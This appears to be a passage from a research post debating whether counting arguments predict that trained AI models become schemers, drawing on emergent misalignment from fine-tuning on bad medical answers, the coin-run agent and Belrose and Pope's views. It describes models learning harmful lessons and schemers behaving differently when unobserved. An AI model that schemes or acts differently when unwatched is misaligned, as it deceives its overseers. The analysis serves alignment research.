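This reply seems right about generalisation, and it agrees with the earlier finding that simple functions fill much more of weight space than complex ones. But another participant in the debate pointed out that once we weight solutions by simplicity, it is unclear what counting them adds. The reply therefore changes the argument, because a long list of possible goals is no longer enough. Someone has to show that the weights that produce schemers take up more space than the rest, and Hubinger accepts that we don't understand weight space well enough to do this.

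Emergent misalignment tests whether we can predict what a model learns by counting the functions that fit its training data, or by counting the weight settings that produce each function. Most functions that fit a set of bad medical answers would produce gibberish on every other subject, but the fine-tuned models give coherent answers, many of them harmful. Counting weight settings does better. The broad lesson has no exceptions, so it should need fewer precise settings, and the broad solution did tolerate more noise in its weights. However, the noise test covers only weights close to particular solutions, and trained networks don't match randomly drawn ones even on simple tasks.

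The same results weaken Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning is strongly biased towards networks that generalise as people want. The bias in these experiments favoured an unintended lesson that surprised the researchers. An older example is a game-playing agent that learned to run to the right because the coin it had to collect was always at the right-hand end of the level. Moving the coin in a few per cent of the training games corrected this. Countless strange strategies would still have fitted the altered games, so the original failure arose because training found a simple wrong strategy that fitted the data, not because there were many wrong strategies to find.

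Belrose and Pope also argue that scheming should be hard to learn, because a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle signs that nobody is watching. This gets some support from the difficulty of training a model to misbehave only when giving medical advice, since that lesson also includes a condition. But the models trained in unusual roles often learned to confine a habit to one instruction without any penalty, so conditional behaviour is not always hard to learn. The difficulty depends on how clearly the model already distinguishes the two situations.
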